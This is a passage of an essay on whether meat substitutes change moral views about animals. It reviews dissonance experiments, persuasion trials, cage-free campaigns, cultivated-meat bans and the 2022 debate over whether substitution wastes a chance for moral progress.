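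The historian Robert Shoemaker, whose research supplies much of the evidence, disagrees with this explanation. He found that most duellists were still gentlemen in the late eighteenth century, although the share who were not had grown. He thinks duelling declined because people came to expect gentlemen to control their tempers, and because people could defend their reputations in court or in newspapers instead. If he is right, opinion changed first and pistols were at most a minor cause.

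Ploughs, by contrast, held a moral system in place. In societies that farmed with hoes and digging sticks, men and women generally shared the work fairly evenly. Ploughing took more upper-body strength and was harder to combine with looking after children, so men did most of it and women worked at home. The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that the descendants of plough-using societies still have less equal views about men and women, and that fewer women among them have paid jobs, own firms or sit in parliament. The effects are small, but they remain after allowing for income, religion, family structure and other differences.

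Hopster and his co-authors say that the plough created a "moral niche", an environment in which some norms survive more easily than others. Customs that helped to preserve those norms then developed. In plough societies, for example, a bride's family was more likely to pay the groom's, which gave parents a reason to prefer sons. Nobody knows how equal these societies were before they adopted the plough, so the evidence shows that two groups of societies diverged, not that one moral system replaced another.

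The plough is a strong counterexample to the idea that opinion automatically follows conduct. The views that ploughing encouraged have outlasted the work by generations, even though office work does not require the strength to handle a plough. A moral view that developed around eating meat could likewise survive after most people had stopped eating it.

The last of their four cases, farm animals, is still in progress. Smartphone footage has exposed conditions on farms, while vaccines and antibiotics have allowed farms to keep huge numbers of animals indoors, out of public view. Hopster and his co-authors conclude that technology can influence morality in several ways, with no uniform pattern, and never determines the outcome by itself. They add that people who see no alternative to a practice may never ask whether it is wrong, or may interpret the evidence in a way that favours it. Psychologists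 have tested a version of this idea with meat.

### Excusing what we eat

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their conduct conflicts with their beliefs. Someone who likes animals and eats them can relieve this discomfort by eating less meat or by deciding that animals matter less. If people choose the second because they depend on meat, a good substitute might let them take animals more seriously.

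Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian tested this in 2010 by giving about a hundred people either dried beef or nuts, then asking them which animals deserved moral concern and how much a cow's treatment mattered. People who had eaten beef expressed concern for fewer animals and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also lowered their ratings of the cow's capacity to suffer, but only indirectly, by lowering the moral status they gave it.

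In a different experiment in 2011, Boyka Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian described a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea and varied whether local people thought of it as food, whether it died and whether humans were responsible. Classing the animal as food was enough to make readers think it less able to suffer, which in turn reduced their moral concern. Saying that it died or that humans were responsible had no such effect. The readers had never eaten tree kangaroo and had nothing to excuse, so dissonance is not an obvious explanation. They may have learned to think of "food" as things that don't feel much.

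Bastian, Loughnan and two colleagues followed with three studies in 2012. People attributed less mind to animals they considered edible. Meat-eaters attributed less mind to a cow or sheep after reading that it would be killed for food than after reading that it would live in a field. People who expected to eat meat soon also played down the minds of food animals more than people who expected to eat fruit.

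None of these studies had many more than a hundred participants. Psychologists later repeated the first two of the 2012 studies with about a thousand people and found both patterns again. They did not test the effects of eating meat or expecting to eat it, which bear most directly on the idea that dependence on a practice distorts moral judgement.

Dello-Iacovo says this research shows that simply eating animal products reduces how much mind people attribute to animals, a stronger claim than the experiments justify. He suggests that replacing meat could begin a "virtuous cycle", in which people who eat fewer animals come to care more about them and then support further change. The experiments make this plausible, but they measured small shifts within a single session, not how someone's views change after years without meat. Vegetarians tend to attribute more mind to animals, but that may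 be why they gave up meat.

### Reading about a substitute

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation that studies the expansion of moral concern, tested whether news of better substitutes would make people more critical of animal farming. In *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition*, Harris (2020) analysed responses from 1,502 American adults who had each read one of four short articles. The articles were about cultivated meat, plant-based products that closely imitate meat, simpler plant-based foods, and the use of mobile phone data to prevent traffic jams.

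They then answered five questions about animal farming. Three were about whether they would support bans on factory farming, slaughterhouses and all animal farming. The other two were about whether they would join a demonstration against factory farming and how uncomfortable they felt about the food industry's use of animals.

People who had read about cultivated meat or realistic plant-based meat were less opposed to animal farming, by 0.17 points on the five-point scale, and the two new technologies had similar effects. The article about simpler plant-based foods made no difference compared with the one about traffic. The 0.17-point effect is small, but it is evidence against the hope that a promising substitute makes people more willing to condemn the old practice.

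But it does not contradict the dissonance experiments. Harris also found that the articles had no significant effect on how much mind people attributed to animals or on their discomfort with the food industry. Readers may have cared about animals as much as before but seen less need for a ban if technology was going to solve the problem.

A later experiment by the Sentience Institute (2022), with 1,520 people, casts some doubt on that explanation. Reading about welfare reforms, such as moving hens out of cages, could also suggest that the problem was being dealt with, but it had no significant effect on participants' opposition to animal farming. Information about current farming practices somewhat increased their opposition. However, reforms leave the industry in place, so they may reassure people less than the prospect of replacing it.

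### When people like the substitute

*The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs* (Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt, 2024) provides the best evidence on how these results fit together. It starts from a model in which people partly choose what to believe. In the model, a person's guilt about meat depends on the harm they think each meal does, multiplied by the number of meals they eat. If someone who eats 100 meat meals a year persuades themselves that the harm per meal is 1 instead of 3, they reduce their guilt by 200 units. If a substitute cuts the number of meals to 20, the same self-deception reduces guilt by only 40 units, so they have less reason to keep it up.

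The model predicts that a substitute will increase moral concern if people want it and have no effect if they would never buy it. It does not predict that concern will fall.

To test this, the researchers asked 6,000 Americans to read about an ordinary meatball, a plant-based one or one made from cultivated meat, which was not yet on sale. Half of the cultivated meat group also read comments from earlier participants calling the product "disgusting" and "unnatural". Almost everyone then watched a video from an undercover investigation of a pig farm before answering questions about the ethics of meat.

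Reading about cultivated meat lowered people's agreement that vegetarian food was morally preferable by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The plant-based meatball had no significant effect. Neither product significantly changed how much of a possible $20 bonus people chose to give to a charity for farm animals.

People who liked cultivated meat more did express more moral concern, but they may have been more sympathetic to animals in the first place. The critical comments help with this problem because chance determined who saw them. They made cultivated meat less appealing and lowered people's ratings of how much meat production harms animals by 0.06 points out of five. They did not significantly change whether people thought vegetarian food was morally preferable. The evidence that liking a substitute causes greater moral concern is therefore a very small effect on one belief. Even that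 effect counts as evidence only if the comments worked solely by making cultivated meat less attractive. Reading that cultivated meat is unnatural might instead have made meat from animals seem more natural, and so easier to defend.

Freitas-Groff and colleagues think some readers saw cultivated meat as a threat to something they enjoyed. Nearly 40% said they were not interested in it at all, yet most expected to eat it, as if they thought they might have to. The plant-based meatball caused no similar reaction, perhaps because people had already seen plant-based products arrive without replacing ordinary meat. Nickel and colleagues anticipated such a response, suggesting that the mere prospect of a breakthrough could make people hold more firmly to their existing values.

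An experiment by Espinosa and Treich in 2021 had the opposite result. French students who learned of a substitute for foie gras made fewer arguments in favour of meat. Many people already have doubts about foie gras and few eat it often, so a substitute threatens less of their ordinary diet than a new kind of meatball does. Students may also be more open to new foods than the general public.

These findings are compatible if the moral effect of a substitute depends on whether people use it. Eating meat, or expecting to, gives people a reason to think less of animals, and a substitute removes that reason only if they adopt it. Hearing about one they have never tasted doesn't make them less dependent on meat, and it may annoy them or persuade them that no further action is needed.

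Researchers could test this directly by giving randomly chosen households a good meat substitute at a low price for a year or more, then comparing their views of animals with those of households that kept buying meat. They should also ask about a use of animals that the substitute does not replace, such as leather or racing, to see whether any new concern extends beyond meat.

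## Meat, 2010 to 2026: trials of persuasion and of substitutes

Researchers can measure how persuasion and substitutes affect meat-eating as it happens, instead of reconstructing their effects from old petitions and price lists. Since 2010, researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of ways to persuade people to eat less meat, and companies have sold increasingly close imitations of it. Neither approach has yet reduced meat-eating by much. Persuasion has achieved more when aimed at companies and lawmakers. Eight American states have restricted cultivated meat, and did so before most of their residents could buy any.

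### Asking people to eat less meat

*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) is the most careful summary of the trials. It pools 41 randomised studies, which tested 112 interventions on about 87,000 people. Most of the interventions used leaflets, films, text messages or lectures to argue for eating less meat and animal products on grounds of health, the environment or animal welfare. Others used messages that vegetarian dishes were becoming popular, or moved those dishes to eye level on a canteen menu.

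On average, the interventions reduced consumption of meat and other animal products by 0.07 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much consumption varies between people. If people ate an average of ten meat meals a week, with a standard deviation of four, this effect would mean about one fewer meal every three and a half weeks. Appeals to animal welfare had an average effect of only 0.03, or about one fewer meal every two months. Researchers are more likely to publish trials that worked. After correcting for this, Green and colleagues estimated the overall effect at 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero.

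Earlier reviews reached more optimistic conclusions, largely because they included weaker evidence. Green and colleagues excluded trials that measured only attitudes or intentions, had fewer than 25 people in a group, or stopped measuring on the day of the intervention. A diner who chooses a vegetarian lunch because of a sign may eat more meat at dinner, and a trial that ends at lunch will not record this. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that narrowly missed these criteria, the average effect rose to 0.20.

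They also separately analysed 17 studies that tried to reduce only red and processed meat. These had a larger average effect (0.25) but did not measure whether people ate more chicken or fish instead. If people did, the result could be worse for animals, since it takes well over a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one steer.

Only two studies of canteen or menu layout met the standard, and no eligible trial changed the price of meat. Baptista, Garnett and Öström, in *How can consumer science help the foodservice industry replace meat?*, reviewed attempts to steer diners with dish names, labels and information. These attempts usually influenced only people who were already cutting down on meat, and often only while the trial lasted.

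### Ethics lessons and till receipts

Teaching has produced some of the better results. In 2020 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported an experiment with more than 1,300 students in large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups studied an argument for vegetarianism and others studied charitable giving. The researchers examined campus restaurant receipts for nearly 500 of the students instead of relying on what students said they ate.

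The share of meal-sized purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. The seven-point fall is roughly 0.14 standard deviations, twice the average that Green and colleagues found. Opinion changed more than purchases. After the classes, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29% of the other group.

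Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante ran a similar trial with a single 50-minute talk on how meat affects the climate and people's health. The talk reduced the share of students' purchased meals that contained meat by about 5.6 percentage points, and the effect showed no sign of fading in three years of purchase records.

Both trials involved students who could easily pick a different dish, and neither could track what they ate off campus. The students also had to sit through the argument, whereas someone handed a leaflet can throw it away. An hour of attention may have made the difference, but campaigners can rarely get that from the general public.

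### What people tell pollsters

People can express far more radical views in polls than their shopping suggests. In 2017 the Sentience Institute surveyed about 1,100 American adults on farm animals. Some 47% agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses, although only a few per cent of Americans are vegetarian. Only 33% agreed with a ban on animal farming, so some people apparently supported banning slaughterhouses but not animal farming. Agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University repeated the slaughterhouse question and got almost the same result.

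The wording seems to explain much of this. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read out, and this one did not mention that a ban would take meat off the shelves. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities used more balanced wording, fewer than one in five Americans supported a ban.

Real votes also suggest that the first figure was too high. In November 2024 Denver voted on whether to close the city's only slaughterhouse, which processed lambs. Nearly two-thirds voted against closing it, although residents could still have bought meat from elsewhere. On the same day about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large livestock farms. In 2022 Swiss voters had rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming by 63% to 37%.

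People's accounts of their own diets are not much more reliable. Prospect cites a poll in which almost half of British consumers said they were eating less meat than a year earlier, but recorded falls in consumption have been small. The rising cost of living contributed a good deal to the sharpest recent one.

### Cage-free eggs

Campaigners have done better when they tried to change what shops and restaurants sell. In 2008, 63% of California's voters approved a law giving hens more room. Ten years later they voted by a similar margin to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, including eggs from other states. Animal charities also threatened food companies with bad publicity. McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch its American restaurants to cage-free eggs within ten years, and did so by early 2024. The share of American laying hens kept outside cages rose from about 4% in 2010 to about 40%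 at the end of 2024.

Many Californians must have voted to require cage-free eggs even though they did not choose to buy them. This need not be hypocrisy, because a shopper who pays extra for cage-free eggs changes almost nothing alone, whereas a voter helps impose the same rule on everyone. A company's pledge to use only cage-free eggs works similarly, because its customers get them without having to think about it.

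The comparison with appeals to individuals is not quite fair, though, because the campaigners asked for much less. Cage-free eggs cost somewhat more than ordinary ones but are otherwise the same food. In the gap model, a weak moral objection can outweigh such a small gap, but giving up eggs altogether takes a much stronger one. Americans still eat at least as many eggs as they did in 2010, and farms still slaughter cage-free hens when they stop laying well. Like Bergh's campaigns for working horses, these campaigns have improved a practice without reducing it.

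### Would a perfect substitute be enough?

Supporters of substitutes hope that people will not have to give anything up. According to the price, taste and convenience hypothesis, the large majority of consumers would switch to plant-based meat if it matched animal meat on those three things. In terms of the gap model, this would mean that price, taste and convenience make up nearly the whole gap. If people also value meat because it seems natural or their families have always eaten it, part of the gap would remain.

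Jacob Peacock's *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) set out the evidence against the hypothesis. His revised version, published in the journal *Appetite* in 2026, reached the same conclusion.

In 2018 the economist Peter Slade asked Canadians to make a hypothetical choice between burgers and told them that all the burgers tasted the same. At equal prices, 65% would have bought beef, 21% the plant-based burger and 11% the cultivated one. Peacock also discusses a field experiment in a university dining hall, where most students kept choosing meat even though they could choose plant-based meat just as easily.

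A study in Singapore comes closer to isolating the effect of a label. According to GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) on cultivated meat, everyone ate the same ordinary chicken nuggets, but the researchers told some people that theirs were plant-based or cultivated. People accepted the "cultivated" nuggets less readily than the others. When the researchers also explained the benefits of cultivated meat, acceptance rose to about the level for ordinary chicken. This suggests that part of the remaining gap is due to unfamiliarity, which could fade. But the study didn't test what people would buy every week.

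Defenders of the hypothesis reply that nobody has yet tested it properly, because no product has met all three conditions. The Good Food Institute (GFI), which Friedrich founded to promote these products, acknowledges in its *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) on plant-based foods that most categories cost two to four times as much as the animal version in American shops in 2025. It adds that researchers were still working towards equal taste. Asking people to imagine that the burgers taste the same and meet the other conditions can't establish what they would do with real burgers that did.

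The reply is fair, but it defends only the claim about a perfect product. If price and taste matter as much as the hypothesis implies, sales should also rise as products get closer to parity. In American shops, plant-based beef cost 14% more than ordinary beef in 2024 and 8% more in 2025, mainly because ordinary beef had become more expensive. Yet unit sales of plant-based meat and seafood as a whole fell by 11%. The pattern in Europe was more encouraging. Astley's *Europe's plant-based food retail market grows as prices become more competitive* reports that price gaps narrowed in most categories across six countries in 2025 and that sales volumes grew. But Mishra (2026) notes that while sales rose in Germany, Italy, France and Spain, they fell in Britain and the Netherlands.

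Many supporters of substitutes make a weaker claim, that people will not switch in large numbers until substitutes match meat on price, taste and convenience, and that other things may matter after that. Peacock's evidence does not contradict this. But if only the weaker claim is true, someone will still have to persuade people to choose the better products.

### What shoppers bought in 2025

GFI's American figures show how differently plant-based meat and milk are doing. The catering figures in the table cover what restaurants, canteens and cafés bought from large distributors, and include tofu and bean burgers as well as imitation meat.

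| Plant-based product | Sales in 2025 | Change in dollar sales since 2024 | Share of all meat or milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat and seafood, shops | $1 billion | −10% | Just under 1% |
| Milk, shops | $2.7 billion | −2% | 13% |
| Meat and other proteins, catering | $291 million | −7% | |
| Milk, catering | $288 million | +16% | 13% (by weight) |

Worldwide, however, shops sold an estimated $6.6 billion of plant-based meat and seafood, 4% more than in 2024 after adjusting for inflation. Europe accounted for most of the growth.

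Plant-based milk won its share of American retail sales despite costing more than cow's milk, so an equal price is not always necessary. Some people buy it because they cannot digest lactose, and others like oat milk in coffee. These buyers want something different from cow's milk, whereas people who buy imitation sausages usually want something like the real thing. Price still matters, though. GFI thinks catering sales grew partly because large chains stopped charging extra for plant-based milk from late 2024. The retail share also overstates how much plant-based milk people buy, because it measures spending. If plant-based milk costs twice as much per litre, 13% of spending buys only about 7% of the milk.

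Sales figures alone are not enough to tell how much meat plant-based products replace, because a vegetarian who buys a plant-based burger may be eating it instead of beans. The average American household that bought plant-based meat in 2025 did so only about once a month, so most buyers probably kept eating ordinary meat.

Economists look for displacement by studying how meat sales change when plant-based meat becomes cheaper. If shoppers treat the two as alternatives, meat sales should fall. The studies Peacock reviews have conflicting results, and some estimates suggest that cheaper substitutes might increase meat consumption. That could happen if, for example, a discount brought people to the freezer aisle and they bought both kinds of burger, but the estimates could also reflect noise in the data.

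Even if every purchase of plant-based meat replaced a purchase of animal meat, the effect so far would be small. Plant-based products account for just under 1% of spending on meat in American shops, so without them people would have bought at most about 1% more animal meat. Unit sales of conventional meat and seafood grew by about 1% in 2025.

There is better evidence for milk. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that Americans' purchases of cow's milk fell five times as much between 2013 and 2017 as sales of plant-based milk rose. Even if every extra carton of plant-based milk had replaced a carton of cow's milk, substitution would explain only a fifth of the decline. Americans had already been drinking less milk for decades, so crediting oat and almond milk with the whole fall would be a mistake, like crediting kerosene with the whole decline of American whaling.

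### Cultivated meat in 2026

The idea of cultivated meat is much older than the industry. Flynn (2026), in *Sunday Edition*, quotes Winston Churchill's 1931 prediction that people would escape "the absurdity of growing a whole chicken" to eat the breast or wing. To make cultivated meat, companies take a small sample of animal cells, feed them sugars, amino acids, fats and vitamins in a steel vessel, and harvest the meat.

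In its 2026 report, GFI counted seven companies with permission to sell cultivated meat or seafood. The legal markets were Singapore, the United States and Australia. Singapore has also approved cultivated beef from the Israeli company Aleph Farms, according to a forum post by Helen Normand. Britain is assessing an application to sell cultivated foie gras, and Species Unite's *Another US state bans cultivated meat* suggests that products could reach British shops in 2027.

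Little cultivated meat has been sold, even where regulators allow it. In the United States, regulators cleared cultivated chicken from two companies in 2023, and two expensive restaurants briefly served it. In 2025 a few restaurants offered Wildtype's cultivated salmon, and one Californian grocer briefly sold a product made with Mission Barns' cultivated pork fat. CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026) reports that by April 2026 nobody was producing cultivated meat for sale in the country. Australians can order cultivated quail from Vow, whose Sydney factory is the largest cultivated-meat factory in the world and grows cells in a 20,000-litre vessel.

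The cost of making cultivated meat has fallen greatly. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, Friedrich (2026) recalls sharing a chicken nugget with a friend in 2016 and guesses that it cost about $15,000. In March 2025, more than 60 people ate a five-course dinner of cultivated meatballs and salmon in Washington. Several companies say they have cut the cost of the liquid that feeds the cells to 20 cents a litre or less, a fall of more than 99% in a few years.

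But feed is only one cost, and GFI says that reliable figures for the cost of factories and equipment are still lacking. Investors have also become more cautious. They put $73.9 million into cultivated meat companies in 2025, about half as much as in 2024, in a year when AI companies received nearly half of all venture funding. Some observers have already written the industry off, as Friedrich acknowledges in the title of his essay.

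### Who would eat it?

In surveys, support for cultivated meat varies widely depending on whether the question is about trying it, buying it or eating it regularly. In an American poll for GFI in June 2025, 30% said they were very or extremely likely to try a free sample, and another 29% said "somewhat". Only 19% said they were very or extremely likely to buy any. In Australia, 26% said they would eat it regularly at home, and 69% said they would not eat it regularly at all.

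Around half of consumers in a survey of four European countries said they would try cultivated meat, from 44% in Belgium to 56% in Spain. But some 59% would not buy it if it cost more than ordinary meat, 48% would eat it only if taste and texture were the same, and 51% feared long-term effects on their health. The health concern suggests that acceptance depends on trust as well as price, taste and convenience. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) lists safety, consumer trust and compliance with Islamic dietary law as the main remaining hurdles. Religious authorities in Malaysia and several other places have ruled that cultivated meat can be halal under certain conditions.

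Few of the people surveyed have tasted the product, and the polls on slaughterhouses show that what people tell pollsters can be a poor predictor of what they do. The surveys are better evidence that opinion is unsettled than that any particular share of people will buy the product.

### Banned before most people could buy it

The United States first approved cultivated meat in June 2023. By the following spring, lawmakers in seven states had introduced bills to ban it, according to Fortune (2024), and a Democrat and a Republican had jointly proposed keeping it out of school lunches nationwide. Eight states and two European Union countries now have a ban or a moratorium.

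| Place | Measure | Year passed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | National ban | 2023 |
| Florida | Ban | 2024 |
| Alabama | Ban | 2024 |
| Mississippi | Ban, extended to cultivated dairy in 2026 | 2025 |
| Montana | Ban | 2025 |
| Nebraska | Ban | 2025 |
| Indiana | Two-year moratorium | 2025 |
| Texas | Two-year moratorium, from September 2025 | 2025 |
| Hungary | National ban | 2025 |
| South Dakota | Five-year moratorium, to 30 June 2031 | 2026 |

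Other laws restrict what companies may call their products. Twenty-three American states have labelling rules for alternative proteins, according to RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States*. In March 2026 EU policymakers agreed to stop companies from using "meat" and 31 related words, such as "bacon" and "chicken", for plant-based and cultivated foods. Austria's government has committed to opposing EU approval of cultivated meat, though the country has not banned it.

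Companies have challenged some of the bans in court. A federal appeals court ruled that national meat inspection law does not override Florida's ban (Protein Report, *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge*, 2026). The decision will probably encourage other states.

Lost sales do not easily explain the bans on cultivated meat, because the product had taken hardly any sales from conventional meat. A university meat scientist in South Dakota told News From The States that companies were still trying to make it affordable and that ordinary grocery stores did not sell it. The dispute was about what cultivated meat might become. Its backers had said publicly that they wanted to replace animal farming, which gave farmers and their representatives years of warning. By contrast, the companies that electrified streetcars wanted to cut their costs and did not object to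 keeping horses.

The timing also made a ban politically easy. Americans in the 1970s could oppose whaling while giving up almost nothing themselves. Similarly, a legislator who bans cultivated meat in 2026 can please farmers without taking away anything most voters eat. Banning a product is much harder once millions of people buy it every week.

Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy* reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, presented the state's ban on cultivated meat as protection against a scheme by "the global elite" to make everyone eat insects or meat from a petri dish. Italy's government presented its ban as a defence of tradition. Such arguments make eating cultivated meat a sign of which political side someone is on, and a lower price may not remove that part of the gap. They may also appeal to a feeling that Freitas-Groff and colleagues noticed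 in their experiment, where some readers seemed to treat cultivated meat as a threat to food they enjoyed.

Conservatives and farmers are divided over bans on lab-grown meat. Scott-Reid (2025), in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*, reports that some ranchers oppose them. Seven states declined to advance bans in 2025, with lawmakers citing consumer choice and innovation. South Dakota's governor, Larry Rhoden, vetoed a permanent ban in February 2026. In a letter quoted in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*, he told lawmakers "you won't catch me eating these products" but objected to outlawing food that federal regulators allow. He then signed the five-year moratorium, which carries a penalty of up to 30 days in jail.

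The political debate that this substitute set off has mostly been about farmers' livelihoods, safety, tradition and the freedom to choose. Little of it has been about whether it is wrong to kill animals for food, the moral question that the substitute's inventors cared about.

More than a fifth of Americans live in the eight states, so the laws could matter a great deal if the product becomes competitive. Most of the earlier substitutes faced no such laws. Master sweeps sabotaged the chimney brush, but Parliament never banned it. A closer precedent is margarine, which American dairy farmers fought with taxes and bans from the 1880s. Wisconsin did not allow shops to sell yellow margarine until 1967, about a decade after Americans began eating more margarine than butter. The laws slowed margarine's spread but did not stop it. However, margarine was much cheaper than butter, and cultivated meat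 does not yet have that advantage over chicken.

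## The 2022 argument that substitution wastes a chance for moral progress

If cultivated meat survives the state bans and becomes cheaper and tastier than meat from animals, most people could stop eating slaughtered animals without ever deciding that slaughter was wrong. Some animal advocates think this would be a loss. Fai (2022), in *Could it be a (bad) lock-in to replace factory farming*, argued that humanity probably has only one chance to end factory farming for moral reasons, and that substitutes could remove it. He wrote the post in five hours, without research, and invited criticism. Dello-Iacovo developed the argument three months later.

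### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises:

1. People can end a practice for moral reasons only while it exists.
2. Ending it for moral reasons teaches a society something that helps the later victims of other practices.
3. A good enough substitute ends the practice before people have given it up for moral reasons.

If all three are true, substitution deprives later victims of help they would otherwise have had. The argument is about bypass, in which a practice ends without the moral deliberation that might have condemned it.

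The first premise is nearly true by definition. A parliament could still ban factory farms after the last one had closed, but nobody would lose anything by it, and Fai thinks a society shows a different character when it accepts a loss. He calls the missed chance a "lock-in", meaning only that the option is gone, though the word usually refers to values that have become permanent. The other two premises are empirical, and he supports them mostly with intuitions.

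Even if the premises are true, they do not show that anyone should hold substitutes back. That advice also requires a reasonable chance that people would end the practice for moral reasons if they had to. Suppose that substitutes would certainly end factory farming soon, and that this is worth *B*. Without them, a moral campaign would succeed with probability *q*, after a delay that costs *D*, and would teach a lesson worth *L*. If the campaign failed, factory farming would continue. Waiting is then better only if

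*L* > *D* + *B* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If the campaign has a 10% chance of success, the lesson must be worth more than nine times as much as ending factory farming, plus enough to make up for the harm caused by the delay. Fai could accept that, because he counts effects over billions of years, in which later victims might vastly outnumber today's animals. But any lasting harm from leaving factory farming in place would also add up over that time.

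### What later victims might lose

Fai's worry about later victims combines four claims, and the historical evidence is better for some than for others.

One objection to substitution is that it leaves future campaigners without a precedent. The author imagines that substitutes end factory farming in 2030 and that people in 2100 face another moral catastrophe, perhaps the exploitation of digital minds. Campaigners would see that humanity had given up factory farming only for food that was better in every way. The author himself had little hope for moral progress until he became moderately convinced that slavery had ended mainly for non-economic reasons.

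Concern did spread to other causes among the people who organised against the slave trade. Wilberforce, for example, also took up the causes of climbing boys and of animals treated cruelly. But the society for climbing boys formed before Parliament abolished the slave trade, so that victory cannot have inspired it. The public seems to have learned less, since householders went on paying for climbing boys long after slavery had ended in most British colonies. More recently, the campaign against whaling turned many people against killing whales, yet factory farming kept growing.

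People may also start waiting for technology before acting on a moral problem. Fai hears this from fellow advocates, who accept that wild animals suffer terribly but want to postpone helping them until better tools exist. Dello-Iacovo thinks cultivated meat could set an especially strict standard, because its makers promise to match or beat meat on taste, cost and health. People might then expect a substitute that good before giving up anything else. Harris found that opposition to animal farming fell slightly among people who read about new meat substitutes. This fits the worry, although it concerns the practice being replaced rather than a later one.

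Substitution may also create false confidence. If a country bans factory farming once it is no longer profitable, its citizens may believe they have made more moral progress than they have, and assume that whatever remains legal is acceptable. But moral change achieved by persuasion can have the same effect. For example, late in the nineteenth century, European governments cited the suppression of slavery as a reason to colonise Africa. The Sentience Institute's experiment on welfare reforms found no clear sign of such complacency.

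The best-supported claim is that substitution leaves other uses of the same animals untouched. Fai lists fashion, pets, experiments, medicines, pigments and waste treatment, and adds possible future uses such as growing replacement organs. In his example, cheap cultivated meat has ended farming for food by 2030, but manufacturers have begun to farm a billion insects to make semiconductors. Campaigners might ignore such a small industry until it outgrew the one they had just seen disappear. Whaling followed a similar course. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, but manufacturers later put whale oil in margarine. Persuasion can also be narrow, as when Britain freed its own slaves but went on buying cotton that American slaves had picked.

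### Losing the gain, or only the momentum

Whether a moral victory helps later victims depends on how long its effects last. Dello-Iacovo describes two ways progress can snap back, which he calls "rubber banding". Either the level of progress returns to where it would have been without the victory, or the gain survives but the rate of progress returns to what it was before.

He illustrates both with campaigns for cage-free eggs. If the egg industry fights back and returns all its hens to cages within six years, the level has reverted. Some hens have had better lives, but no hen benefits after that. If the original farms instead stay cage-free, but the campaign inspires others abroad that all fail, only the rate has reverted. Hens on the original farms still benefit each year, but the yearly benefit stops growing.

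To see how much the difference matters, suppose a made-up index of how well a society treats animals would rise by 1 point a year without a campaign, and a campaign adds 10 points at once. If opponents steadily undo the gain over five years, the total benefit is 25 point-years. If the 10 points last and progress continues at 1 point a year, the benefit reaches 500 point-years after fifty years. If the campaign also permanently raises the rate to 1.2 points a year, the benefit after fifty years is 750 point-years, and the gap between the index and its level without the campaign is still growing.

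The missed-chance argument depends on a victory for one group causing a lasting increase in the rate of progress for others. Such an increase is harder to achieve than a lasting gain for the original victims. Dello-Iacovo gives the example of concern for farm animals that never spreads to artificial minds.

Some practices have grown again after persuasion or substitution reduced them. France restored colonial slavery in 1802, and whaling grew again after the arrival of kerosene. Dello-Iacovo adds another reversal, the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling on abortion. He notes that most well-known moral gains seem to have lasted, but that people may forget the ones that did not. He advises putting gains into law while they are popular. Like Witwicki, he accepts that technology is harder to reverse than social change. This gives substitutes an advantage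 in keeping a practice rare, though an invention can still lose its market if the old product becomes cheaper again.

Overall he moved only slightly towards the view that social change leads to better long-term results than technological change.

### Why not change attitudes afterwards?

Tobias Baumann, who writes about reducing future suffering, replied to Fai that ending factory farming and changing attitudes to animals are different goals. He agreed that attitudes arguably matter more in the long run and that cultivated meat might not change them, but he asked why people could not change their attitudes later. Fai answered that they could, but that this might be less likely because advocates would feel relieved and move on. He added that change under economic pressure might be shallower, though he called this point very speculative.

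The history of whaling and horse labour gives Fai some support. People turned against whaling while ships were still killing whales, so campaigners could film the killing and demand a law against it. Machines permanently replaced most working horses, and no mass movement against horse labour followed. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that attitudes change more easily while people can still see the practice.

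However, Baumann's reply does not depend on the same practice surviving. If attitudes to animals are what matters, people can form them by arguing about leather, racing or experiments on animals. Another commenter, Holly Morgan, suggested wild animal suffering as a further topic. Fai accepted that his argument would be much weaker, or even useless, if advocates kept fighting for other animals.

His argument also assumes that moral and economic motives compete, though he admits that they can work together. *Animal sentience messages outperform health safety messages in promoting cultivated meat* summarizes two British experiments in which an appeal to animals' capacity to feel promoted cultivated meat to pet owners better than an appeal to health and safety did. Someone who buys cultivated meat because animals can feel has not avoided the moral question.

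### Do people reason better once they have a substitute?

Tejas Subramaniam gave the reply that changed Fai's mind. He drew on the idea behind the dissonance experiments, arguing that people who no longer depended on meat would have less to defend and might listen. He doubted that the scale of today's suffering makes people more receptive, because someone who does not accept that animals matter will not be moved by a larger number of them. He also suggested that advocacy groups could campaign against other uses of animals once meat required less of their effort.

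A social psychologist in the same discussion added that people who cut down on meat for their health may later tell themselves they did it partly for the animals, because that makes them feel like good people, and then cut down more. Tobias Leenaert, who wrote *How to Create a Vegan World*, agreed that moral arguments are easier to accept when people have little to lose.

Freitas-Groff and colleagues have evidence that people would rather not think about the matter while they still eat meat. Before showing participants the pig-farm video, they asked how much of a possible $20 bonus each would give up to avoid it. The average was around $9, although some people may just have wanted to avoid a gruesome film. The researchers also estimated that, for someone who liked cultivated meat, news of it would raise agreement that vegetarian food is morally preferable by 0.18 points out of five. The standard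 error was 0.47, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. This result doesn't rule out Subramaniam's hope, but it offers little support for it.

*A pessimistic perspective on animal welfare social change* describes the most hopeful version, in which many people become vegetarian in practice and some of them join the animal movement. It calls this unlikely.

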